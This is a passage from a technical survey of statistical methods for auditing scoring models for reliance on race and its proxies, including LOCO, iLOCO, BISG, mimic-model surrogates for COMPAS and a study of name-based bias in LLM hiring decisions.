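Each of the 100 runs used 2,000 records and forests of 500 trees. At ρ = 0.2, every method identified the used feature. At ρ = 0.8, that feature's LOCO value dropped sharply, while its decorrelated LOCO, Shapley and disentangled importance values all stayed at 16 or more. Normalised LOCO also dropped, although its true value in a linear model does not depend on ρ. The forests probably caused this drop. In an example with 21 equally correlated features, *Feature Importance* reports that forest-based estimates of normalised LOCO fell further below the true value as the correlation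 rose. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely corrected the underestimation. An auditor could do the same, though the example was linear and so favoured this correction.

Giving the unused feature a score of 8 is a serious drawback in an audit. For the postcode lender, which never uses race, the Shapley value of race is 40.5, half of the 81 that race explains on its own. For the duplicate lender it is 112.5. An auditor therefore can't tell from a positive value whether a lender uses race or something associated with it.

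Disentangled importance also depends on the transformation. If two features are identical and only one affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 5, one transformation assigns an importance of 25 to each. With the transformation used for the table, each feature's importance approaches 12.5 as ρ approaches 1.

The same study checked confidence intervals for LOCO with 100 to 750 records. Intervals with 90% target coverage contained the true value of zero in 94% to 99% of cases. The check covered only the eight irrelevant features that were independent of everything else, and left out the unused feature that was correlated with the used one. Race is such a feature in the data of a lender that does not use it.

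### Distortion or correct answer?

Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the coefficient the natural measure of importance in a linear model. Correlation makes a coefficient harder to estimate but doesn't change its value, and they want importance to behave the same way. They still accept in *Feature Importance* that LOCO's shrinkage is "technically correct", because dropping a duplicated feature doesn't reduce accuracy, but they worry that users will conclude that the formula doesn't use the feature.

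*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* defends the shrinkage. It proposes, as a minimal rule, that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature is independent of the outcome given all the others. In its house-price example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, so someone who wants to know what each contributes on its own has reason to discount both. The paper accepts that this discount may be a distortion for other purposes. It also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes the case of the duplicate lender.

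Bladen and colleagues take no side.

If the allegation is that the formula deducts points for race, the shrinkage is a distortion. The auditor should then use paired queries, or decorrelated LOCO if only the log is available and the correlations are moderate.

LOCO is useful for testing whether removing race would make a difference. If a regulator is considering an order to delete race from a lender's form, a LOCO value near zero suggests that the order would achieve little, because a retrained model could reproduce almost the same scores from proxies. If the lender argues that it needs race to predict repayment, the auditor can run LOCO on repayments. That defence looks weak if accurate surrogates predict almost as well without race.

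Removing the correlation can also discard information that matters to an auditor. Suppose a tenth of all applicants have A = 1, a fifth of all applicants live in one district, and a lender deducts 30 points for A = 1 only in that district. If the applicants with A = 1 are spread evenly across districts, 2% of all applicants lose points and ψ is 16.2. If they all live in that district, 10% lose points and ψ rises to 45. Decorrelated LOCO is 16.2 in both cases, although the rule harms five times as many people in the second.

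### Unstable training

The discussion so far has mostly assumed near-optimal surrogates. Real surrogates vary with the training sample and with random choices such as a neural network's starting weights, and this variation alone can make LOCO reject. The error in a LOCO estimate is the excess risk of h minus that of g, plus the sampling error of the test set, which shrinks like 1/√n. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, the excess risk of flexible learners such as neural networks may shrink more slowly, in which case the surrogates' errors dominate even in large samples.

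Averaging the predictions of B models, as suggested for the two-surrogate protocol, reduces only the part of the excess risk that varies between training runs. If the outputs of any two models have correlation r, averaging multiplies that part by r + (1 − r)/B. With r = 0.5, ten models reduce it to 55% of its single-model value, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as a learner's failure to find any pattern in postcodes.

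The study compared averaging models' predictions before computing LOCO with averaging the LOCO values of separate models. It used three standard test functions with 20 features and 512 records, with 100 repetitions of each experiment. The networks had more than 3,500 adjustable weights. On all three functions, averaging predictions gave LOCO values closer to the truth and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The advantage was larger when the models were trained on different resamples of the data than when they differed only in random choices during training. For methods that alter a feature's values without refitting, the choice of averaging method made little difference, because the same model appears on both sides of the comparison and most of its error cancels.

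They also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, from 50 blood proteins. A combination of ten boosted-tree models had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the average single model. For some proteins with a known link to body fat, averaging separate LOCO values gave error bars that largely overlapped zero, while the combined model estimated their importance more clearly. These results support the simulation findings but can't confirm them, because the true LOCO values are unknown.

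The sample size is realistic for an audit, but noise made up half the variance in the simulated outcomes. A deterministic lender adds no noise, so surrogates would probably vary less between training runs and averaging would help less. Averaging is still an easy precaution, and it leaves the sign test valid. An auditor could also repeat the whole training process with different random seeds and report the range of results. If race looks important with one seed and not with another, the finding depends more on how the surrogate was trained than on how the lender makes decisions.

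### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of learner, may make better surrogates. Such a model has already trained on many other tables. It takes the auditor's labelled records as context and predicts new ones without further fitting. For LOCO, the auditor runs it once with the attribute's column and once without.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, against three kinds of boosted trees and a regularised linear regression. They created 48 scenarios by varying the number of training records (200 or 1,000), the number of features (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the form of the true relationship. They ran each scenario 50 times and measured errors on 2,000 new records in each run.

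Their design includes two kinds of feature pair that an auditor would recognise. In one kind, the first feature affects the outcome and the second is only a proxy for the first. When the relationship is linear, the first feature's true LOCO value falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.19 at ρ = 0.9, while the proxy's is always zero. In the other kind, the outcome depends on the average of both features, and each has a true value of 0.25(1 − ρ²), or about 0.05 at ρ = 0.9.

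The foundation models generally ranked features by LOCO value more accurately than the boosted trees. When only interactions between features affected the outcome, the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for the boosted trees. The foundation models also estimated the features' relative importance with smaller errors. Their advantage was less clear in identifying which features had a LOCO value above zero, and in one difficult case they did worse. With 1,000 records, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and only interactions affecting the outcome, about 67% of TabPFN-3's top-ranked features were relevant, compared with 57% for TabICLv2 and an average of 75% for the boosted trees. An auditor would face similar conditions when looking for a protected attribute that has a close proxy and matters only in combination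 with other features.

The linear regression did well when the true relationship was linear or had simple thresholds, but poorly when only interactions mattered.

To save computation, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees once, with all the features available, and reused those settings for the refits. They note that the settings may not suit a model with fewer inputs. In an audit, this could make h worse than it needs to be and so exaggerate the importance of race. Tuning g and h separately on the training half, by the same procedure, would reduce that risk.

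All the features were normally distributed and correlated only in pairs, whereas race is usually binary and related to many fields. The scoring also required knowing how many features were relevant, which an auditor does not know. The study measured how well LOCO ranks features but not how often a test would flag a proxy whose true value is zero, so it is more useful for choosing a surrogate than for deciding whether to trust a p-value.

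## Theory and simulations on pairs of features

A lender can leave race off its form and still recover it from two permitted fields. An auditor who tests the fields one at a time may miss this. Which tests fail depends on how the information is spread across the two fields.

### Redundant and complementary pairs

In a redundant pair, each feature carries the same information about the protected attribute. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives the example of zip code and county, which may overlap in what they reveal about race. In a complementary pair, only the combination reveals the attribute. The paper's example is the digits of a zip code, which may be informative only together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing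 history, which reveals it through a combination of visits.

Tschantz points out that the language people speak at home is much more strongly associated with being an immigrant once the analyst knows which country they live in. Speaking Spanish at home suggests that someone is an immigrant in Norway but not in Spain. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the legal example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone does not reveal sex, because the school also has female graduates, but everyone above a certain age who attended is male. According to the paper, European courts will probably accept at least some of these "complex proxies", though nobody yet knows how many.

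Partial information decomposition splits the information that two features carry about A into four parts: what only the first carries, what only the second carries, what both carry, and what only the combination carries. Real pairs usually have a mixture of these parts. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) calls the information that one feature carries by itself "statistically visible". An auditor who correlates each feature with race can find only this part, so a purely complementary pair passes the screen.

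### Interaction LOCO

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, combine three LOCO values into one measure for features j and k:

iLOCO = Δj + Δk − Δjk.

Here Δj is the average increase in error after refitting the predictor without feature j, and Δjk is the increase after refitting it without both j and k.

Suppose a lender gives a yes-or-no score that equals A for every applicant, and half the applicants are in each group. A predictor with no useful information predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25.

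If two features are both copies of A, dropping either one doesn't increase the error because the other remains, but dropping both increases it by 0.25, so iLOCO = 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

The river and the savings society in the earlier example are a complementary pair. Race there is an exclusive-or of two independent, evenly split features, so either feature is useless without the other. Dropping one or both raises the error by 0.25, so iLOCO = 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.25.

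| Pair | Correlation of each feature with A | LOCO of each feature | LOCO of the pair | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

The main weakness of single-feature LOCO is that it misses features that can replace each other, such as the two copies. It detects the exclusive-or, which a correlation screen misses, because removing one feature ruins the prediction. Little and colleagues motivate their measure by arguing that LOCO may miss features that matter only together, because removing one might have little effect, but this does not happen in the exclusive-or case.

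The LOCO value of the pair is 0.25 in both rows. An auditor who only wants to know whether the score depends on the pair can therefore drop both features at once and apply the ordinary sign test, with its exact guarantee. iLOCO adds information about how the two features' contributions combine.

All these values hold only if the surrogates can learn the pattern. A linear surrogate can't represent an exclusive-or, so every entry in the second row would be zero. Decision trees can also have trouble learning it, because the first split on either feature doesn't reduce the error.

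### What the sign of iLOCO means

Let V(jk) be the accuracy gained by adding both features to a predictor that has neither, and V(j) and V(k) the gains from adding only one. Then Δj = V(jk) − V(k), Δk = V(jk) − V(j) and Δjk = V(jk), which gives

iLOCO = V(jk) − V(j) − V(k).

So iLOCO is positive when the two features together improve prediction by more than the sum of the improvements from each alone. Little and colleagues interpret a positive value as an important interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the other. Their derivation splits the formula into uncorrelated parts, and the interpretation can fail when features are correlated.

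Suppose a lender doesn't ask for age, but records how old applicants were when they opened their first bank account and how many years ago that was. The two numbers add up to the applicant's age. If each has a variance of 100 and their correlation is −0.8, age has a variance of 40, and each number alone explains only a tenth of it. A lender that deducts one point for every year in either field deducts one point per year of age. With linear surrogates, iLOCO is 40 − 4 − 4 = 32, even though the lender's formula is a sum with no interaction. The result is still a useful warning for the auditor, because the pair reveals age far better than either field alone.

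A value near zero is harder to interpret. If a score is the sum of two independent components, one that either feature reveals on its own and one that only their combination reveals, and each contributes 0.25 to the pair's LOCO value, then iLOCO is −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, even though the pair's LOCO value is 0.5. This is another reason to report the LOCO value of the pair alongside iLOCO.

### Simulations and two data sets

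Little and colleagues estimate iLOCO in two ways. The split version fits four predictors on half the records (one with all the features, one without j, one without k and one without both) and measures their errors on the other half. The minipatch version fits thousands of models, each on a small random subset of the records and features. To predict an applicant's outcome without feature j, it averages the models that used neither j nor that applicant, so it needs no refitting or separate test set.

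Their main simulations had 500 records and 10 independent, normally distributed features, five of which affected the outcome individually. The first scenario added an interaction between features 1 and 2, and the second also included several other pairwise interactions. Each minipatch had 100 records and two features. Over 20 repetitions with kernel methods, random forests and neural networks, they counted how often each measure gave features 1 and 2 the highest value of all 45 pairs. Both versions of iLOCO generally ranked this pair first more often than three existing interaction measures did.

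The third scenario had only a three-way interaction between features 1, 2 and 3. Little and colleagues treat the pair (1, 2) as irrelevant and count detecting it as an error. The split version ranked this pair first about a quarter of the time, while the minipatch version almost never did. They suggest that splitting the data made the estimates unstable.

The definition of iLOCO offers another explanation. With independent features and squared error, a feature's LOCO value is the sum of all the variance components that involve it. *sensobol* (2021), which describes software for this kind of analysis, writes the sum for the first of three features as

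T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃,

with every term divided by the total variance. Adding the corresponding sum for feature 2 and subtracting the one for the pair leaves S₁₂ + S₁₂₃. The three-way component therefore belongs to the pair's iLOCO value by definition. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) contain it too, so if the interaction is strong, each of the three pairs should come first about a third of the time. A rate of a quarter is not far from that. The minipatch models had only two features each and could not represent a three-way interaction, so their low rate may be a limitation of the models and not a sign of greater accuracy.

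An extension of iLOCO to sets of three features found the right triple nearly 90% of the time when the triple's effect was strong. When applied to a pair, the general formula for larger sets gives a score with the opposite sign from the formula above, so an auditor should check which formula a program uses.

To study redundant pairs, Little and colleagues simulated a linear outcome with two relevant features correlated at 0.3 or 0.9. As the features' effects grew, the pair reliably had the most negative iLOCO value. Ranking features by individual LOCO values often failed to put these two at the top, especially at the higher correlation.

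They also checked the coverage of 90% confidence intervals for pairs with and without an interaction. The split version's intervals reached the intended coverage once the sample was large enough, and the minipatch intervals covered the target slightly more often than intended. With 50 repetitions, though, a measured coverage of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The theorems behind these intervals are asymptotic, so they don't guarantee 90% coverage for an auditor with 1,000 test applicants. The split version assumes that records are independent and that the individual contrasts aren't too lopsided relative to their spread. The second assumption fails if the contrasts don't vary, as can happen when a lender ignores both features. The minipatch version also requires that predictions not differ too much between patches and that the number of records per patch grow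 more slowly than the square root of the sample size. The simulations use a fixed 20% of the records in each patch, which eventually violates that last condition as the sample grows.

The main advantage of minipatches is speed. With 500 records and 20 features (190 pairs), the minipatch version took 27 seconds and the split version 145 seconds, both on several processors. The H-statistic and Faith-Shap, two of the older measures, took 27 and 20 hours. With 10,000 records and 500 features, the minipatch version took just over three minutes and the split version about an hour and a half. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) develops the idea further for single features. In simulations with 200 records and 50 features, its intervals often lay above zero for a weak feature strongly correlated with a neighbouring one, while those of the competing methods included zero.

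Little and colleagues applied iLOCO to two real data sets, neither of which has a protected attribute. The first contains 1,728 cars, and the task is to predict how acceptable each is to buyers. Medium price with low maintenance costs was among the strongest interactions. So was "4 doors" with "5+ doors", but these are mutually exclusive categories of one field, so giving each category its own column probably explains part of that result. An auditor who did the same with postcode districts could get similar artefacts. The second data set contains 15,972 cocktail recipes with ratings, and the notable pairs included coffee liqueur with espresso. The results are plausible, but nobody knows the true interactions in either data set.

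### An exact test for one pair

An auditor can avoid the asymptotic theory by applying the sign test to the split version. Let g be the surrogate with all the features, and let h with a subscript be a surrogate without the features named there. For each test applicant, compute

C = error of hⱼ + error of hₖ − error of hⱼₖ − error of g.

Little and colleagues average these contrasts to get their estimate. The auditor instead counts the positive contrasts, or the negative ones when looking for a redundant pair.

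The test for positive contrasts has the null hypothesis that the median of C is at most zero for these four surrogates. As with a single feature, the test is exact at any sample size. C is +0.25 for every applicant in one worked case and −0.25 in the other, so the test would reject in the right direction with a handful of applicants.

But the median can again miss an effect that the mean detects. Suppose half the applicants live in flood zones, and half have surnames that begin with A to M, independently of where they live. A lender deducts 40 points from flood-zone residents with surnames from A to M, because only the office that handles those names checks the flood map. With ideal surrogates and squared error, C is +300 for applicants who meet exactly one of the two conditions and −100 for everyone else. The mean is 100, so iLOCO is positive, but only half the contrasts are positive, so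 the sign test has no power.

The ordinary LOCO test on the pair detects this lender easily. Removing both surname and area increases the squared error by 900 for those who lose points and by 100 for the rest, so every difference is positive. This test also uses only two surrogates, whereas C combines the errors of four. Any of the four may fit badly for reasons unrelated to the lender, so the precautions for two surrogates matter more for C.

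### Testing all 190 pairs

Testing every pair of 20 features requires 211 surrogates: one with all the features, 20 that each leave out one, and 190 that each leave out two. False alarms are a bigger problem than the extra computation. At the 5% level, 190 tests could produce 9.5 false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each pair to about 0.026%.

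With 100 test applicants, the auditor then needs 68 positive contrasts for a significant result, compared with 59 for a single pair chosen in advance. With 1,000, the threshold rises from 527 to 556. If 55% of the population has a positive contrast, the power with 1,000 applicants falls from 93% to about 36%. Restoring 93% power would take about 2,400 test applicants. Looking for negative contrasts as well doubles the number of tests.

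Pairs are still manageable, but 20 features form 1,140 triples, and a form with 200 fields has 19,900 pairs.

The auditor can run fewer tests by using the training half to find pairs that predict race, then testing only those pairs on the other half. If 10 pairs remain, the threshold with 100 test applicants is 64. The screen has to model the two features in a pair jointly, since screening them separately would discard complementary pairs.

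A screen also needs a cut-off, and averages can mislead. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* measured associations in a well-known set of US census records, using a scale on which 1 means two variables are interchangeable. The association between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271, although nearly everyone listed as "husband" was male and nearly everyone listed as "wife" was female.

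Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor accuses many features by trying different populations, measures of association and sets of other features to hold fixed. The Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs covers these choices only if the auditor makes them before using the test half. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a criterion that is consistent across feature types, relationship shapes and group sizes, which would leave less room for fishing.

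### Surname and home area

Surname and home area are the best-known proxy pair, because researchers and regulators deliberately use them to estimate race. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

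P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, usually from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in the area. The sum runs over all groups r′.

Suppose there are two groups, and 70% of people with a certain surname belong to the first. If 4% of the first group and 1% of the second live in a certain area, the probability that a resident with that surname belongs to the first group is 0.7 × 0.04 / (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01), or about 90%. US regulators have used this method of combining surname and location in fair-lending work, including a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013.

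The formula assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that if an analyst knows someone is White, learning that their surname is Smith must add no information about where they live. The paper notes that broad racial categories can violate this assumption, since people with Korean and Indian surnames, for instance, may count as one group but live in different neighbourhoods. Xin and colleagues add that relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

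*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) uses voter records from Florida and North Carolina, which include race, to isolate the effect of this assumption. It calculates every term of the formula from the same voters whose race it then predicts, so any error must come from the assumption. *ℓBISG* (2026), which describes a newer version of the method, measures how strongly names depend on location within each racial group. For most groups, stronger dependence was associated with less precise predictions of race and more biased estimates of racial disparities.

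The assumption also limits what kind of pair BISG can handle. Write I for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The complementary information about A minus the redundant information equals

I(s; g | A) − I(s; g).

Under the BISG assumption the first term is zero, so the pair can't be more complementary than redundant. For the river and the savings society, the formula would give everyone a 50% probability of belonging to each group, even though the two features together determine race. An auditor who adapts BISG to other fields would miss such pairs.

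An auditor who has no race data can't use BISG estimates to check whether surname and area predict race, because BISG calculates its estimates from those two features, which therefore predict them perfectly. Errors in the estimates also distort measured disparities.

### Relying on the pair without using race

Suppose an auditor who has records of applicants' race shows that surname and area together predict race, and that the lender's score relies on both. This would not show that the lender uses them as a proxy for race.

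The lender with the flood map is a counterexample if surname and area identify race correctly for 90% of its applicants, but flood risk and the first letter of a surname are jointly independent of race. The pair's LOCO value is 300 and its iLOCO value is 100, so both findings are true, and more data would confirm them. Yet a quarter of each racial group loses 40 points. The lender could replace every surname with its first letter and every address with "floods" or "doesn't flood" without changing any scores, and these replacements together carry no information about race.

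*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) discusses a similar bank that lends only in certain zip codes, where the choice of zip codes happens to be unrelated to race. Its definition of proxy use excludes this bank, since proxy use requires a single intermediate computation inside the model that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and can also change the output when its value changes. In the flood lender's formula, the check for a flood zone and a surname from A to M affects the score but is unrelated to race.

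Datta and colleagues measure a computation's association with the protected attribute and its influence on the score, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For the postcode lender, the relevant computation is whether an applicant lives in the penalised district, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other live. Its association with race is about 0.16, and replacing its value with that of a random applicant changes the score half the time. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds, and Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a particular use is acceptable.

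Datta and colleagues' method requires access to the model's code, which the lender's auditor doesn't have. They argue that tests of association alone can't separate harmless reliance from disguised use of race. For example, a bank could offer loans to keen customers in white areas and to uninterested ones in Black areas. If half of each group is keen, both groups get offers at the same rate, although the bank has used area to infer race. They also prove that no definition based only on a model's input-output behaviour can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. One is that a model still counts as using race if its owner replaces the race field with a perfect predictor of race, and another is that a model whose inputs are all independent of race never counts as using it.

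*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that whenever known facts make one feature a proxy for a protected one, two decision processes can be constructed that are equivalent given those facts, even though one is biased under the paper's definition. The duplicate lender, whose formula could use either race or the customer code, is an example.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapts the earlier definition of a proxy to linear formulas, where a proxy can be any combination of the weighted inputs, including fractions of them. In one of its illustrations, the first input is too weakly associated with the protected attribute to be a proxy, and the second has too little influence on the output. Adding 70% of the first input's contribution to all of the second's meets both thresholds.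 A search limited to whole features or whole pairs could miss this combination. The paper's search method needs the formula's coefficients, so the auditor could run it only on a linear surrogate, and the result would apply to that surrogate.

Tschantz finds it odd that the definition of Datta and colleagues requires the association to work in both directions. If a gym's locker rooms are segregated by sex, someone's sex can be inferred from their locker, but not their locker from their sex. The locker is therefore not a perfect proxy for sex under this definition, though the locker room is. Tschantz also doubts that association and influence are enough for proxy discrimination. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is associated with race and affects a prediction of sickle-cell anaemia, but it would be strange to call this proxy discrimination. A stricter definition would require that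 the model use the feature because of its association with race. That depends on how the model came about, which an auditor can't learn by querying it.

The auditor can still narrow the question by submitting one application repeatedly with surname-and-area combinations drawn from real applicants, keeping all other fields fixed. For each combination, recorded race or BISG gives the probability that an applicant belongs to each group. If the average score changes with that probability, the formula responds to something in the pair that is associated with race. For the postcode lender, moving an application into the penalised district lowers its score by 30 points, and residents of that district are more likely to have A = 1. For the flood lender, scores differ between combinations, but the average is the same at every probability. The auditor should compare different types of applicant separately,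 because otherwise the bank that treats keen and uninterested customers in opposite ways would pass.

If more people of one race lived in flood zones, the flood lender would fail this check too, even with its formula unchanged. The auditor would then have to decide whether flood risk is a legitimate reason for the difference.

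## Controlled checks on models whose inputs are known or set

The flood lender example uses an invented formula and an invented population. Some studies have tested auditing methods on real records, using models whose inputs the researchers knew or could set. None of them uses LOCO, but Tan and colleagues come close because they train surrogates on logged scores, as the lender's auditor would.

### Surrogates for known scores

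Their surrogate, the mimic model, adds up a separate curve for each feature, so an auditor can see how much each one contributes. They first tried it on a published formula that estimates whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The formula gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if the sight or sound of criminal activity was a secondary reason, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops from 2012, each described by 40 features, and trained the surrogate on the scores. It recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This is about the easiest case possible, because the formula is a sum, like the surrogate, has no random element, and uses only inputs that are in the data.

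The second check used a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police say the score uses eight of the 16 features in the released data and does not use the other eight, which include race and sex. A surrogate trained on all 16 showed effects for the eight used features and none for the rest, even though its predictions were typically off by about 17 points on a 500-point scale. This check relies on the police's own statement of which features the score uses.

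Tan and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on the same records to predict actual involvement in shootings instead of the scores. This model did give weight to the eight unused features. An auditor who ran LOCO on shootings would therefore probably have flagged features that the police formula doesn't contain, which is the same mistake as testing the lender on repayments.

A flat curve for race is still limited evidence that a model is free of racial bias. Tan and colleagues suggest that keeping race in the surrogate can reveal bias even in a model that does not take race as an input. This works only if the data lack the proxies that the model uses. Otherwise an accurate surrogate attributes the whole effect to the proxy, as it would for the postcode lender. The Chicago result supports the police's claim about the model's inputs, but the eight features used could still include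 proxies for race.

### COMPAS and the missing-input test

The surrogates did much worse on COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the data through a public-records request, and it covered fewer than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Tan and colleagues tried four kinds of surrogate, from a linear regression to a random forest, with root-mean-square errors between 2.00 and 2.11 points. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, an error of 2 points would mean an R² of about 0.52, far below what Liu and Yang's surrogates achieved.

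Adding 3,000 defendants lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 raised it only to 2.1, which suggests that the data lacked some of the score's inputs. The score's documentation confirms this, according to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). Apart from age, the general COMPAS score uses questionnaire items about criminal involvement, education and work, and substance abuse. Outside researchers had all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse.

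COMPAS is therefore a good way to try the missing-input test, which checks whether the mimic model and the outcome model tend to make large errors about the same people. Suppose the lender deducts 40 points from applicants who recently lost a job, and the auditor's records don't show job losses. A tenth of applicants have lost one, and 45% of them default, compared with 5% of the others. If job loss is unrelated to the recorded features, the mimic model spreads the deduction over everybody, taking 4 points off each score. It is wrong by 36 points for people who lost a job and by 4 points for the rest. The outcome model gives everyone a 9% chance of default, so it makes its large errors on people who default, half of whom lost a job. The sizes of the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.42.

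For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. The correlation was close to zero for the Chicago score, the stop-and-frisk score and the ratings of Lending Club, an online lender. The test was correct for COMPAS, the one score whose data were known to be missing inputs, and for the stop-and-frisk score, whose data included every input. The inputs to Lending Club's ratings are not public. The best surrogate's predictions of those ratings were typically off by about 2.5 points on a scale from 2 to 36, so either the surrogates were too simple or the company used inputs that the test can't detect.

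The test can miss an input in two cases that matter for discrimination. The first is when the missing input doesn't predict the outcome. If the lender secretly penalised people for something unrelated to repayment, such as their race as guessed from a photograph, the mimic model would make errors but the outcome model would not, and the correlation would be zero. So the test would miss the inputs that have no business justification. The second is when the missing input splits the applicants in half. If half of them had lost a job, the mimic model would be wrong by 20 points for everyone, and errors of equal size can't correlate with anything. A hidden deduction for sex could easily have this effect. Correlating the signed errors instead of their sizes would fix the second problem but not the first.

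False alarms are possible too. If the data include very few applicants over 70, both models may fit them badly, and their errors will be correlated even though no input is missing.

LOCO can reject when some of a model's inputs are missing from the data, even if race is not an input. Suppose that among defendants who match on everything recorded, the unrecorded answers raise the scores of one racial group by an average of one point. Assume the groups are equally large, the recorded features are independent of race, and the surrogates' remaining errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. Knowing race then improves the prediction for about 55% of defendants, which the sign test will usually detect with 1,000 test records. The results would be the same for a formula that added one point for defendants in that group.

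The same ambiguity affects the race curve in the COMPAS surrogate. The surrogate gave African American defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcome model did. The difference could reflect race itself or answers to questions such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues consider such analyses invalid when so many inputs are unmeasured, because a surrogate will use the available inputs as substitutes for the missing ones.

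Missing inputs that are unrelated to race do less harm, because they only add noise.

### Obscuring a feature and its traces

To audit a model for reliance on race, Adler and colleagues alter every other feature until it no longer reveals race, then run the unchanged model on the altered records and see how much its outputs change. If the median income is 30,000 in one group and 40,000 in the other, the method changes both medians to 35,000, and it does the same at every other percentile. Each applicant keeps the same rank within their group. For a category such as district, the method reassigns just enough people to give both groups the same proportion in each district.

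They tested this on 6,000 invented records with two classes. Feature A was the row number, which determined the class, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The other two features were a random one and a constant. A decision tree trained on these data used only A. The table compares their method's results for this tree with those of an older method that scrambles a feature but leaves its proxies unchanged. The last column shows what retraining without the feature, as LOCO does, should give, based on how the data were built rather than on a result from the study.

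| Feature | Accuracy after scrambling it | Accuracy after obscuring it and its traces | Expected accuracy after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scrambling shows that the tree uses only A. Obscuring shows that its predictions depend on information that B and C also carry. Retraining shows that no single feature is needed, because either of the others can replace it. All three results are correct, but only scrambling identifies the features the tree uses.

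Adler and colleagues also audited a decision tree that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Scrambling sex or race left its predictions essentially unchanged. When they instead obscured sex along with the information about it in other fields, only 87% of the predictions stayed the same. Doing this for race left 92% the same. They note that marital status and household relationship are close proxies for each other, and such fields could also carry information about sex.

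The method tests whether this particular model's outputs would change if race and its traces were removed, whereas LOCO lets a newly trained model use all the traces. For the postcode lender, whose LOCO value is zero, obscuring race would move the share of each group in the penalised district to 50%, which would change the scores of 30% of applicants by 30 points. But obscuring race would also show an influence for a lender that scores people on income alone, if incomes differ by race, so the method can't distinguish a legitimate reason from a disguised use of race.

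It also misses complementary pairs, because it alters one feature at a time. Among the applicants with the river and the savings society, each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the method would change nothing and find no influence. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working feature by feature can't guarantee that all influence is removed.

*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, could in principle handle pairs. Its method trains one neural network to compress a record into a code with no trace of the audited feature, and another to rebuild the record from the code and that feature. The auditor then varies the feature and feeds the rebuilt records to the fixed model. Marx and colleagues tested the method on a handmade model that adds two inputs, x and y, and ignores proxies such as 2x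 and y². With a perfect code, the method assigned the same influence to every version of x and y and none to pure noise. With trained networks the results were similar, except that the noise features had some influence on individual records. Marx and colleagues recommend reporting how well a third network can still predict the audited feature from the code, which would help an auditor detect any remaining traces.

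### Changing only the name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models acting as hiring managers. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the invitation rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

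Their main test is McNemar's test, the large-sample form of the sign test with zeros dropped. For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white name got an interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black name in 443. The four pairs from each job advert are not independent, so they also computed confidence intervals by resampling whole adverts.

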